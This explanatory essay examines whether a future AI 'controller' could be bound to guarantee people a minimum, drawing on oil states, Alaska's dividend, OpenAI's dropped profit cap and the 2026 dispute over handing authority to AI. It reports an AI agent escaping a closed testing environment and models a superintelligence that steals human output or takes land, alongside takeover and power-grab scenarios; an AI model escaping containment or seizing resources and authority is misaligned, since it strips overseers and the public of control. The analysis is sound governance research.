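Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently such governments can behave. The researchers Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, quoted by Drago and Laine, note that both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each country for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the oil money.

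Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt. Rulers who faced a credible threat, as in Oman, built welfare states to stay in power. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect most plots early and defeat an uprising with drones. They also point out that a ruler who gives in to a threat can break the deal once the threat has passed.

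Norway is the best case, with an oil fund that holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine credit the fact that its government was already democratic, competent and largely free of corruption when oil was found. They also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. This is a reason to set up institutions for sharing AI wealth before the wealth arrives.

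We can't tell from a handful of countries how often AI wealth would lead to neglect. But oil states still need some people to pump oil and guard palaces, and they have to prepare for the oil running out. A controller might have neither concern, so the danger of neglect is probably greater than in oil states.

### Whether voters can act in time

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* is Scott Alexander's reply to Laine's essay, which predicts that people's relative wealth will stop changing. Once AI does all the work, nobody will be able to get rich through talent, and once everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone's investments will grow at the same rate. People who own little when this begins will always own relatively little, even if a basic income lets them live very well.

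Alexander thinks governments might well prevent this, and calls their intervention "pretty likely". They could require AI systems to obey the state over the company that built them. Or so many companies and institutions might have powerful AI that no group could overthrow the government. Elections would then still matter, and voters who now reject a wealth tax because the economy needs investors might change their minds when faced with "immortal unemployed plutocrats".

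A tax could reverse the concentration of wealth if it made large fortunes grow more slowly than the economy. Suppose the economy grows by 30% a year and a fortune grows by 20% a year after tax. After 20 years, the fortune is about 38 times as large, but its share of the economy has fallen by four-fifths.

This is a good reply to the claim that inequality must last forever, but a weaker one to the worry about a controller. If every powerful AI obeys the government, whoever runs the government could become the controller. Alexander's hope depends on the government staying democratic throughout the transition. A national wealth tax would also do little for people abroad. Drago and Laine add that a state that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind states that didn't.

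### The Alaska dividend

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a share of its oil wealth every year since 1982. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. The state can invest the fund's principal but can't spend it without another amendment. The legislature later passed an ordinary law to pay residents part of the fund's income.

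Under a formula set by law, the state adds up the fund's net income over the past five years, takes 21% of the total, sets aside half of that for dividends, and divides the money equally among eligible residents. The total payment is therefore a little more than half of the fund's average annual net income.

The next table gives selected payments, not adjusted for inflation. The figures up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. The 2025 figure comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *PFD Holiday closure*, and the 2026 figure from its *2026 PFD Amount*.

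| Year | Payment per person | |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First dividend |
| 1984 | $331 | Lowest |
| 2000 | $1,964 | |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Last before the veto |
| 2016 | $1,022 | First after the veto |
| 2020 | $992 | |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Highest |
| 2024 | $1,702 | |
| 2025 | $1,000 | |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Includes $200 for energy costs |

In 2016, the legislature approved the full amount under the formula, an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of it, leaving about $696 million, and residents got about half of what they had expected. Restoring the money required the votes of three-quarters of the legislators, but they never held the vote.

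State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, beyond the reach of a veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution forbids setting aside state revenue for a special purpose, because its framers wanted each legislature and governor to stay in control of spending. The amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for income coming out of it. Unless voters amend the constitution again, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

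According to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*, a plaintiff said the ruling meant that the governor and the legislature could both ignore the law's mandatory language. That is roughly what has happened. Keithley (2026) estimates in *The Friday column* that the formula would have paid about $3,900 in 2026, more than three times the actual dividend. Keithley campaigns against the cuts and considers them a tax that falls hardest on ordinary families. The roughly $1.8 billion the state kept helped fund its budget, so residents got some of the value back as public services.

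Alaska is a favourable test because most voters receive the dividend and so have a reason to defend it. The state has kept paying it for 45 years, but not in the amount set by law. The dividend in 2025 was $1,000, the same as in 1982, when $1,000 bought far more. The principal, which the constitution protects, was much safer than the dividend, which rests on an ordinary law.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

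OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could take money from investors but capped their returns. It announced that the first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected to set lower ones in later rounds. It called this a first step towards ensuring that most of the value it created would benefit everyone.

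The cap weakened before it disappeared. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online note, cites 2023 press reports that the limit would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this change when the note was written. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would double in about four years and exceed 600 times the investment after ten.

In October 2025, OpenAI removed the cap altogether. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* reports that the business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a social mission that can earn unlimited returns for its investors. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake and Microsoft 27%. The negotiations took 18 months and involved two state attorneys general.

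Whether the public lost by this depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, and only they and the nonprofit had a claim on the company's value.

| Total value | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
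| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

In this example, the foundation does better with 26% as long as the total is below about $1.35 trillion. Above that, it would have received more under the cap, and the difference becomes very large as the total grows. OpenAI's real caps varied, so the actual threshold is different, but the new arrangement still gives charity more if OpenAI is an ordinary success and much less if it earns a windfall, which is when a floor would matter most.

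Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the nonprofit's tax filing. At the end of 2025, the nonprofit's shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion, more than the assets of any other American charity. Its grants that year came to about $41 million, or $1 for every $4,000 it held. If it divided everything it owned among the world's 8.3 billion people, each would get a single payment of about $20.

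The foundation still controls OpenAI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). This control comes from a special "Class N" share, so the foundation would keep it even after selling its whole 26% stake (Bracy, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, 2026). It would then have cash to give away but no claim on the company's later growth. The stake may soon be easier to sell, because in June 2026 OpenAI filed to list its shares (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026).

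Neither arrangement has ever given any member of the public a right to a payment. Astral Codex Ten guesses that the original nonprofit might have distributed its money as a basic income, but OpenAI never committed to that. The investors who wanted the cap removed helped negotiate its terms, while the people it was supposed to benefit did not.

### Five ways to bind a controller

Contracts would be easier to rely on if the beneficiaries could enforce them. A company could sign its promise with an independent trust that represents everyone covered by the floor, can sue for missing payments, and must approve any change. Under such a contract, OpenAI could not have dropped its cap by renegotiating with investors and officials alone. But the trust would still depend on courts to enforce the contract. The company could also move its profits to a business that had never signed, unless the promise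 covered its successors and partners.

A constitution is harder to change than a contract or an ordinary law. Alaska's dividend would be much safer if the 1976 amendment had protected it as well as the fund's principal. Courts can also use a constitution to protect people from unequal treatment. Alaska's first plan, in 1980, based each payment on how long a person had lived in the state, and the US Supreme Court struck it down. But judges rely on officials and soldiers to carry out their decisions, and a controller could replace both with machines. A national constitution also wouldn't cover most of the world's people.

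People may be safer if they already own the assets that pay them. Governor Walker could halve the dividend by changing one number in a budget. If each resident had owned part of the fund outright, he would have had to take property from more than 600,000 people, which is more conspicuous and harder to justify in court. But a stake can still lose value gradually. A company that doubled its shares and gave the new ones to insiders would halve everyone else's stake. Class N shows that control can be separate from ownership, so citizens might hold most of the shares and still be unable to stop this. A controller who ignored the courts could also stop paying dividends.

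An international agreement addresses a different problem, the fear that a generous country will fall behind. If every country with advanced AI spent the same share of its output on the floor, none would lose ground to the others by paying. The agreement could also cover people in countries without AI companies. Each government could gain by hiding some of its output, so governments would have to check one another's accounts. The larger danger is that one country gets so far ahead that it no longer cares what the others do. It would be like the controller in the bargaining example who can get 99 of 100 units alone. The agreement would therefore have to take effect before any country could expect to win by leaving it.

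Developers could also build the minimum into the AI, so that it refuses any order that would push people below it, no matter who gives the order. This is the only one of the five safeguards that might still work after one party has gained control of everything else. It would restore some of the protection that people have when soldiers can refuse orders.

Someone would have to persuade developers to do it, though. Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten that AI companies have an interest in making AI obey the company, and governments in making it obey the government. He suggests checking whether companies' published rules for their models name the company or the government as the final authority. He thinks a polite letter from the White House could easily get those rules changed now, and that the change might have cosmic consequences later. A government could request a floor in a similar letter,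 but one that wanted to become the controller would have no reason to.

Even a sincere developer might fail to keep the promise, because nobody can be sure that a model will follow a rule in situations its training didn't cover. A controller could also retrain the model or build another without the rule. Making the rule impossible to remove would prevent that, but people would then be unable to correct a mistake in it. Alexander raises the same concern about AI that follows its own moral judgement, since people might need an off switch if it tried "something really crazy". A short list of minimums would be less risky than a complete moral system, because the AI would have less to misinterpret.

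These safeguards would work best together. Courts and treaties are strongest early in the transition, when they could require developers to build in the floor and let outsiders inspect the training. Once a controller was beyond the reach of courts and treaties, people would depend on how well the floor had been built in and the training inspected.

### An AI that pays because it needs people

A controller might also keep the promise without any safeguard if it wanted something that people make. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) examines an AI that cares nothing for human welfare and wants as many resources as it can get. In the paper's example, the AI makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people produce. Thompson considers four situations, each worse for people than the last.

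In the first case, governments can still punish theft, so the AI buys its zinc. In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but people can move to the territory of a rival AI. It takes only part of their output, because they would leave if it took everything. In the third case, people have nowhere to go. The AI may still prefer a moderate tax to outright theft, since people who lose everything have no reason to keep producing.

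Suppose theft would bring the AI 100 units this year and 10 in every later year, while a tax would bring 40 every year. The AI will choose the tax if it values next year's income at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. It might even accept legal limits on its own power, such as a fixed tax rate, if doing so encouraged people to produce more.

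In the last situation, the AI has no stake in humanity's future because it deals with people only once. People first choose how much zinc to produce. If they produce plenty, the AI will take everything, but they can choose to produce only what they need to survive. The table shows what the AI would gain from each response, using illustrative numbers.

| What people produce | AI steals | AI pays | AI ignores people |
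|---|---|---|---|
| A large surplus | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Only enough to survive | 5 | 54 | 30 |

If people produce a surplus, the AI's best response is to steal it. If they produce only enough to survive, there is almost nothing to steal, so the AI pays in advance for zinc they will make later. The trade is worth 54 to the AI instead of 60 because it has to wait. People then deliver what they promised, because otherwise the AI would take what little they have. Thompson adapted this part from a model of trade between communities and bandits in late precolonial west central Africa.

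In general, the AI pays if *β* ≥ *I*/*E*, where *E* is its gain from trade, *I* is its gain from ignoring people, and *β* is how much it values a later gain compared with the same gain now. In the example, *β* is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. If *β* is below the threshold, the AI leaves people alone, and they live at subsistence level.

The model depends on the AI wanting what humans produce. As the AI's machines get better at making zinc, it loses less by ignoring people, so *I* rises. If *I* rose from 30 to 54, *β* would have to be at least 0.9 for the AI to trade. At 60, no AI that prefers earlier payoffs would trade at all. Drago and Laine predict the same change for states and companies. They and Thompson agree that the powerful pay people they need, and disagree mainly about whether a superintelligence would need anyone.

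Thompson thinks it would because of comparative advantage. Even if the AI could make zinc better than people can, its time might be better spent designing nanomachines or planning interstellar travel, so it would gain by leaving zinc to humans. This reasoning works for a surgeon who hires a typist because the surgeon can't do both jobs at once, but an AI can copy itself as long as it has chips and energy. People also need food and land, and their brains can't become more efficient. Drago and Laine cite an argument by Matthew Barnett that competition with AI could push wages below what a human needs to survive. If the land that feeds a miner could power a robot that mines twice as much, the AI would gain more by taking the land.

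Three other assumptions matter for a floor:

- People act as one, as in the bargaining example, although each could gain by secretly producing a little extra.
- In the one-chance version, the AI can take goods but can't force anyone to work. Thompson discusses slavery separately and argues that a patient owner would feed, educate and heal slaves if this made them more productive. That would be a reason to keep workers healthy, not to give them an acceptable life.
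- The AI pays for output, so it has no reason to support children, the sick or the very old, unless workers share what they earn.

Thompson also considers an AI that doesn't want anything from people. It would have little reason to rob them, but it could still harm them by accident, for instance through pollution. Thompson suggests people might bribe it to stop. But a bribe works only if people have something the AI wants, and by assumption this AI wants nothing from them. People would then have to rely on its goodwill or on rules that developers built into it.

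Drago and Laine would prefer to keep people economically useful. They recommend AI that makes workers more capable instead of replacing them and, in the long run, AI that serves individual users. This could keep Thompson's assumption true for longer and give people more time to secure a floor by other means. But they also argue that a company that keeps its staff after AI can do the work better and more cheaply will lose to one that doesn't, so this approach would be hard to sustain.

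## Does arguing about floors distract from who governs?

A controller could meet every minimum on a list and still answer to nobody. Some critics therefore want people to use the time before superintelligence to prevent a controller from emerging, and they think talk of dividends and cures makes this harder.

### Taking a controller for granted

Asking what a controller should give everyone else assumes there will be a controller, and people who hear the question often enough may come to take that for granted. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a big AI company who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He doesn't want this, but he thinks nobody can stop superintelligence now and that it leaves no other option. He consoles himself that AI rule would be much better than everyone dying. He has stopped asking whether there should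 be a ruler and is comparing the terms of its rule with extinction, which makes almost any terms look good.

The same assumption can be a reason to build the technology. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) criticises a plan defended by Scott Alexander. Under this plan, the more careful AI companies build very powerful AI well before anyone else, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last possible moment. Alexander prefers this to having worried employees resign and warn the public. Buterin finds the plan far more thoughtful than a nationalistic version he quotes from an American entrepreneur, but he considers the two functionally the same because in both, people who believe they are the good guys rush to get power before the bad guys do, and everyone else has to wait and see how the winner treats them.

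But people can oppose having a controller and still say what they would demand from one. KH did this with the AI-free galaxy, setting terms for a process that KH thinks nobody should start. A document that rejects unchecked power before listing minimums would largely avoid the problem.

### A kindly master is still a master

A change of wording can't answer the objection that people without power are unfree however well a controller treats them. This objection comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who understands freedom as non-domination. In his view, people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with their choices, even if that power is never used. A more familiar view counts people as free as long as nobody actually interferes. For Pettit, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if he goes years without a beating or an unwelcome order, because the master could give either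 tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it.

A slave might make life easier by flattering the master into leaving them alone, but would still depend on the master's mood. Freedom therefore requires more than an absence of interference. A law can interfere with people without dominating them if they share control over those who make it. By this standard, people could be freer under a government that taxes them than under a controller that gives them money.

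The next table compares Pettit's test with a floor of $40,000 a year.

| Who decides, and what people get | Meets the floor? | Free from domination? |
|---|---|---|
| A controller pays $100,000 and could stop tomorrow | Yes | No |
| A controller pays $20,000 | No | No |
| A government that voters can remove pays $20,000 | No | Largely |
| A government that voters can remove pays $40,000 | Yes | Largely |

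Someone who cares about both poverty and domination needs both an income floor and Pettit's test, because the income floor gives the same result for the generous controller and the generous government, and Pettit's test gives the same result for the two governments.

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, applies the slave example to a single project that develops AGI first and gains power over the rest of the world. Everyone else would live at the project's "sufferance", which he thinks may be bad even if the project is benevolent. He also objects to how the project would gain its power. People can legitimately gain influence by persuading others or selling them things, but a project that becomes able to take over the world disempowers everyone else, whatever it intends. He thinks a large international coalition would be better, though still somewhat illegitimate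 unless citizens supported it, and there might not be time to win their support if AI advanced quickly.

Even someone who cares only about how people are treated, and would accept a kind master, has a reason to want checks on power, because the master could turn cruel or be replaced by a cruel one. Suppose a controller pays people generously, but each year there is a 1% chance that it or its successor stops for good. A person with 80 years left to live has about a 55% chance of losing the payments. If checks on the controller cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 8%. Concern for how people are treated would stop being a reason for checks only if the controller were certain to stay kind, and nobody could be certain of that.

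Cotton-Barratt suspects that power would make a controller worse. In his account, most people partly want to do good, and society strengthens this desire by rewarding decent behaviour and punishing the opposite. Very powerful people escape these pressures, and others hide unwelcome news from them. Seth Herd claims almost the reverse, that secure power purifies a ruler because nobody can threaten him. Cotton-Barratt concedes that someone with absolute power would no longer need to do wrong to gain more. He says he arrived at his account by thinking it through and by asking language models about well-known theories, so it is a hypothesis, as Herd's is.

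Cotton-Barratt would prefer to have several projects. They would compete to sell their services, which would make the rest of the world more capable, and they could punish a project that behaved badly. Alternatively, a single project could train the best models and license them to many companies, though that project would still be a single point of control. The essay is deliberately one-sided, and Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that having more developers may make it harder to keep safety standards high. It could also make a floor harder to pay for, because developers who paid would fall behind early on unless they all agreed to share the cost.

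### Do promised benefits buy consent?

Critics also worry that people have only so much attention. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, argues in a position paper that the outsized attention given to superintelligence and AGI undermines effective governance, because highly capable models already need governing. The paper is about the debate in general, but the same complaint applies to time spent on how to divide up galaxies.

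People could also give up power because of the promised benefits. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes the argument that if AI proved better than people at curing illness and averting catastrophes, keeping humans in charge would be unreasonable and perhaps immoral. Supporters compare this to driving, which they think people should mostly give up once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer. But passengers in a self-driving car still choose where to go, and a government can take the cars off the road. People who handed over control of their society might be unable to choose its direction or take back control.

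Rulers have used benefits to keep power, as Oman's did with its welfare state. Oman shows that people can be treated well for a long time while lacking political power. It doesn't show that Omanis would have won democracy if the state had neglected them. It also doesn't show the effect of only discussing benefits, since Omanis received them.

The claim that discussing benefits weakens support for governance is based on reasoning about attention rather than measurement. Researchers could test it by showing one group a proposal for an AI dividend and another group an unrelated text, then asking both how strongly they support independent audits of AI companies. Lower support in the first group would be evidence for the claim, while higher support would suggest that discussing benefits might be a way to interest people in governance.

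Without such a test, the evidence from 2026 is indirect. After months of proposals for dividends and wealth funds, recent polls still found broad support for more oversight of AI (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). The proposals didn't eliminate that support, though they may have reduced it. Some plans address both floors and who governs. Bernie Sanders's bill would create a commission to vote the public's shares, and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, raises the question of who will hold power right after describing a future of widespread flourishing.

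OpenAI's record gives the critics more support. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but said the company didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this. By the end of 2026, OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund and was calling for limits on superintelligence, but it still hadn't said who would check that companies obeyed them. This may be partly because a global decision-making system is harder to design than a fund.

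### What the critics would do first

*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a profile published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists measures that critics could put ahead of a floor. It also contains an invented scenario in which a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid that China will catch up, merges all American AI development into a secret project under a nine-seat council. Apex gets three of the seats and supplies the council's AI. By 2032, the council controls most of the tax base and makes the most important decisions about income redistribution. By 2035, the US economy has tripled, and Apex's executives don't need a coup because the AI advisers, news analysis and government briefings that everyone relies on pass through systems they control.

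Even if every American in this story received a generous dividend, the executives would be just as powerful. The measures Hadshar lists would make it harder for the executives to gain that power.

| Measure | What it would make harder |
|---|---|
| Auditing AI for secret loyalties | Hidden control over the AI that armies and governments use |
| Training AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with power grabs | Using AI to stage a coup |
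| Better security inside AI companies | Secretly altering a model during its development |
| Mandatory disclosure of what AI can do and how developers use it | Building up a large lead in secret |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Executives silencing worried employees |
| Sharing the best AI widely when safe, and with legislators and auditors when not | One group having far more capable AI than everyone else |
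| Building data centres in democracies outside the United States | One country deciding who can run AI |

Hadshar is cautious about how much these measures would achieve, even together. As of September 2025, she knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem and one public round of grants, worth $4 million. Some measures could also backfire. For example, closer government oversight might stop a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. She also acknowledges that concentrated power might reduce other dangers, such as companies neglecting safety to win a race.

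Governance safeguards share the floor's greatest weakness, which is that people in power could scrap or ignore them once they became inconvenient. But unlike a list of payments, safeguards could stop anyone from taking control in the first place. This is a good reason to choose governance if people have time to work on only one of the two.

### Can a floor include political power?

Supporters of a floor can answer that it could guarantee free speech, a vote or a veto as well as money and medicine. Some political goods meet the earlier test of a minimum for every person better than others.

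Everyone can have personal rights, such as the right to speak, to leave, and to refuse changes to their own body or mind. Everyone can also have a vote, but a guaranteed vote has little value unless the result is binding. Otherwise, a controller could hold an election every year and ignore the result.

If everyone could veto major decisions, almost none would pass. If each of 8.3 billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of blocking a decision, the chance that nobody blocked it would be *e*⁻⁸·³, or about 1 in 4,000. A workable veto would therefore have to cover only a person's own life, or belong to a majority or an elected body.

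Including a collective veto or a binding election also turns the floor into a theory of government, because a ruler whom the public can overrule is not a controller. A controller could offer money, cures or even galaxies and keep its position. Including personal rights doesn't change the floor in this way. The theory is very small, since it states what every acceptable government must allow without choosing between presidents and parliaments.

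Including political power would make the floor harder to agree on. Almost 6 billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to Hadshar, and their rulers are unlikely to sign a document that requires such elections. People could write two documents, one on goods and personal rights and another on who may hold power, so that disagreement about the second didn't block the first. But governments and companies might then sign only the first, and the floor would have distracted from who governs, as the critics warn.

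Even a floor that covers only goods could help people judge a governing body. Voters can find out whether a payment has arrived or whether fewer children are dying, which is much easier than finding out whether a model has a secret loyalty. A bad result would show that the body was failing them, but a good result would be less informative because a kindly autocrat could achieve it too.

The remaining reply is that a floor is a fallback in case governance fails. It might have some effect even then, since most of the dictators in the Tokyo experiment responded to requests from people who had no power over them. Whether a floor is worth having depends on how much it weakens efforts to prevent that failure.

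Suppose governance succeeds with probability *g*, in which case everyone is treated decently. If it fails, whoever takes control treats people decently with probability *q*. Suppose also that writing a floor raises *q* by *r* but distracts people enough to lower *g* by *d*. The floor then improves the overall chance of decent treatment if (1 − *g*)*r* > *d*(1 − *q* − *r*). For instance, if *g* is 60%, *q* is 50% and *r* is 10 percentage points, the floor helps as long as it lowers the chance of good governance by less than 10 points. If it lowered that chance by 2 points, the overall chance of decent treatment would rise from 80% to about 83%.

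These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured *r* or *d*. Even people who agree on every fact could disagree about whether to write a floor. Someone who cares only about domination would reject the trade at any *d* above zero, since it makes a controller more likely, while someone who cares only about treatment would accept a fairly large *d*.

### The dispute over handover

The same division between treatment and power appeared in a public dispute in late 2026 about handover, which means people giving AI systems lasting authority over humanity's major decisions. In a takeover, the AI seizes that authority.

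In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo (2026) distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when an AI could betray them and they rely on it not to. They hand off decisions when the AI decides things by itself, whether officially or just in practice. Either can happen without the other. A company that lets an AI run a warehouse but can switch it off at any time has handed off decisions but little trust. A government that signs every order itself has still handed off trust if its AI could overthrow it.

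Teslo brought the subject to a wider audience on November 11. She had recently moved to San Francisco, where many people she met considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better possible outcomes. She objects that people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a civilisation, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also asks how people would remain useful to one another, and how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

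Her main example is an essay by Scott Alexander, who describes five versions of handover, including "Night Watchman", "Parliament of Angels" and "God" (Parekh, 2026, *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*). In the "God" version, which Teslo thinks Alexander favours, once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they would let it arrange the world as it saw fit.

The case for handover is mostly about results. An essay in Forethought's newsletter argues that if people hand control to AIs, they should choose AIs that think deeply about ethics and act on their conclusions, even when these differ from current practice. Otherwise, AIs might make the moral mistakes of 21st-century humans permanent. Hadshar has the same fear about a few people holding power, and imagines the blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians becoming permanent policy. She thinks society is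 more likely to notice its mistakes if many people keep the power to disagree and experiment.

On November 25, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. The company told her it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

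Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, Castro reports. He wrote that people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, and compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were efficient. This is close to Pettit's view. He also distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talk about human control while selling products that automate just as much. Axios stood by its report.

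One idea Mills cites falls between governing and completing a task. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values. He didn't say this should happen. An AI that decided what everyone received would have much of a controller's power, even if its official task was only to run the economy.

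Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with even greater support inside AI companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks on the subject, which leaves room for doubt. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found that Amodei's denial matched his other public statements. The beliefs of Amodei's colleagues are weak evidence of his own, although they matter for what the company might do.

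Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that nobody voted to build machines that replace people, and that nobody would if given the chance, so a company trying to build them can't claim to respect democracy. If he is right, the criticism applies equally to OpenAI.

OpenAI published its own position, *People must remain in control of the future*, on November 30. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who signed it, say that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how far it surpasses people. They argue that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). By this argument, an AI that gave people everything they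 wanted would still be unacceptable if they couldn't control it.

Under OpenAI's proposal, companies would agree on limits to how capable AI may be relative to people, and would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The company says it paused work on its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a closed testing environment, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company's post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check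 that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't.

Mowshowitz doesn't want a handover either, but he thinks that every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence, is worse or "severely unstable". He summarises the position of most AI companies as "The Plan is No Plan", meaning that they know people don't want a handover and talk about democracy in the hope that somebody will work out the details later. He also discusses Boaz Barak's proposal to use aligned AIs to monitor other AIs and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. This would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

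| Who | View of handover | Main reason | Outcomes or authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters described by Mills | In favour, in many cases | AI could cure diseases and prevent disasters better than people | Outcomes |
| Forethought's newsletter | If it happens, the AIs should reflect on ethics | This would avoid permanent moral mistakes | Outcomes |
| Mowshowitz | Unwanted, but hard to avoid if anyone builds superintelligence | The alternatives are worse or would collapse | Mostly outcomes |
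| Teslo | Against | Most of humanity has not consented | Mostly authority |
| Amodei | Against AI government, for automating many tasks | Self-determination matters more than efficiency, but automation can save lives | Authority for government, outcomes for tasks |
| OpenAI | Against | People should control their own future | Authority |
| Lovely | Against building the technology | Nobody voted for it | Authority |

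Williams is missing from the table because his post is mainly about what Amodei believes.

A floor matters most to people who argue about outcomes. It could help them decide which handovers would be acceptable, for instance by ruling out any AI that wouldn't guarantee health care. No list of goods would satisfy people who argue about authority. They face Mowshowitz's question of how people could stay in charge of something much more intelligent than they are. OpenAI's limits would avoid this problem by keeping AI from getting that far ahead, which is close to the one alternative Mowshowitz accepts. But companies that fell behind would be tempted to break the limits, and without inspections or penalties, the charge of instability applies to this plan too.

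People who lost the argument about who governs might still get a second chance. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) argues that AIs might return decisions to humans after a handover, and that people therefore shouldn't dismantle their institutions while AIs are in charge. A floor could guarantee that elections, courts and legislatures continue, even if they had little to decide at first.
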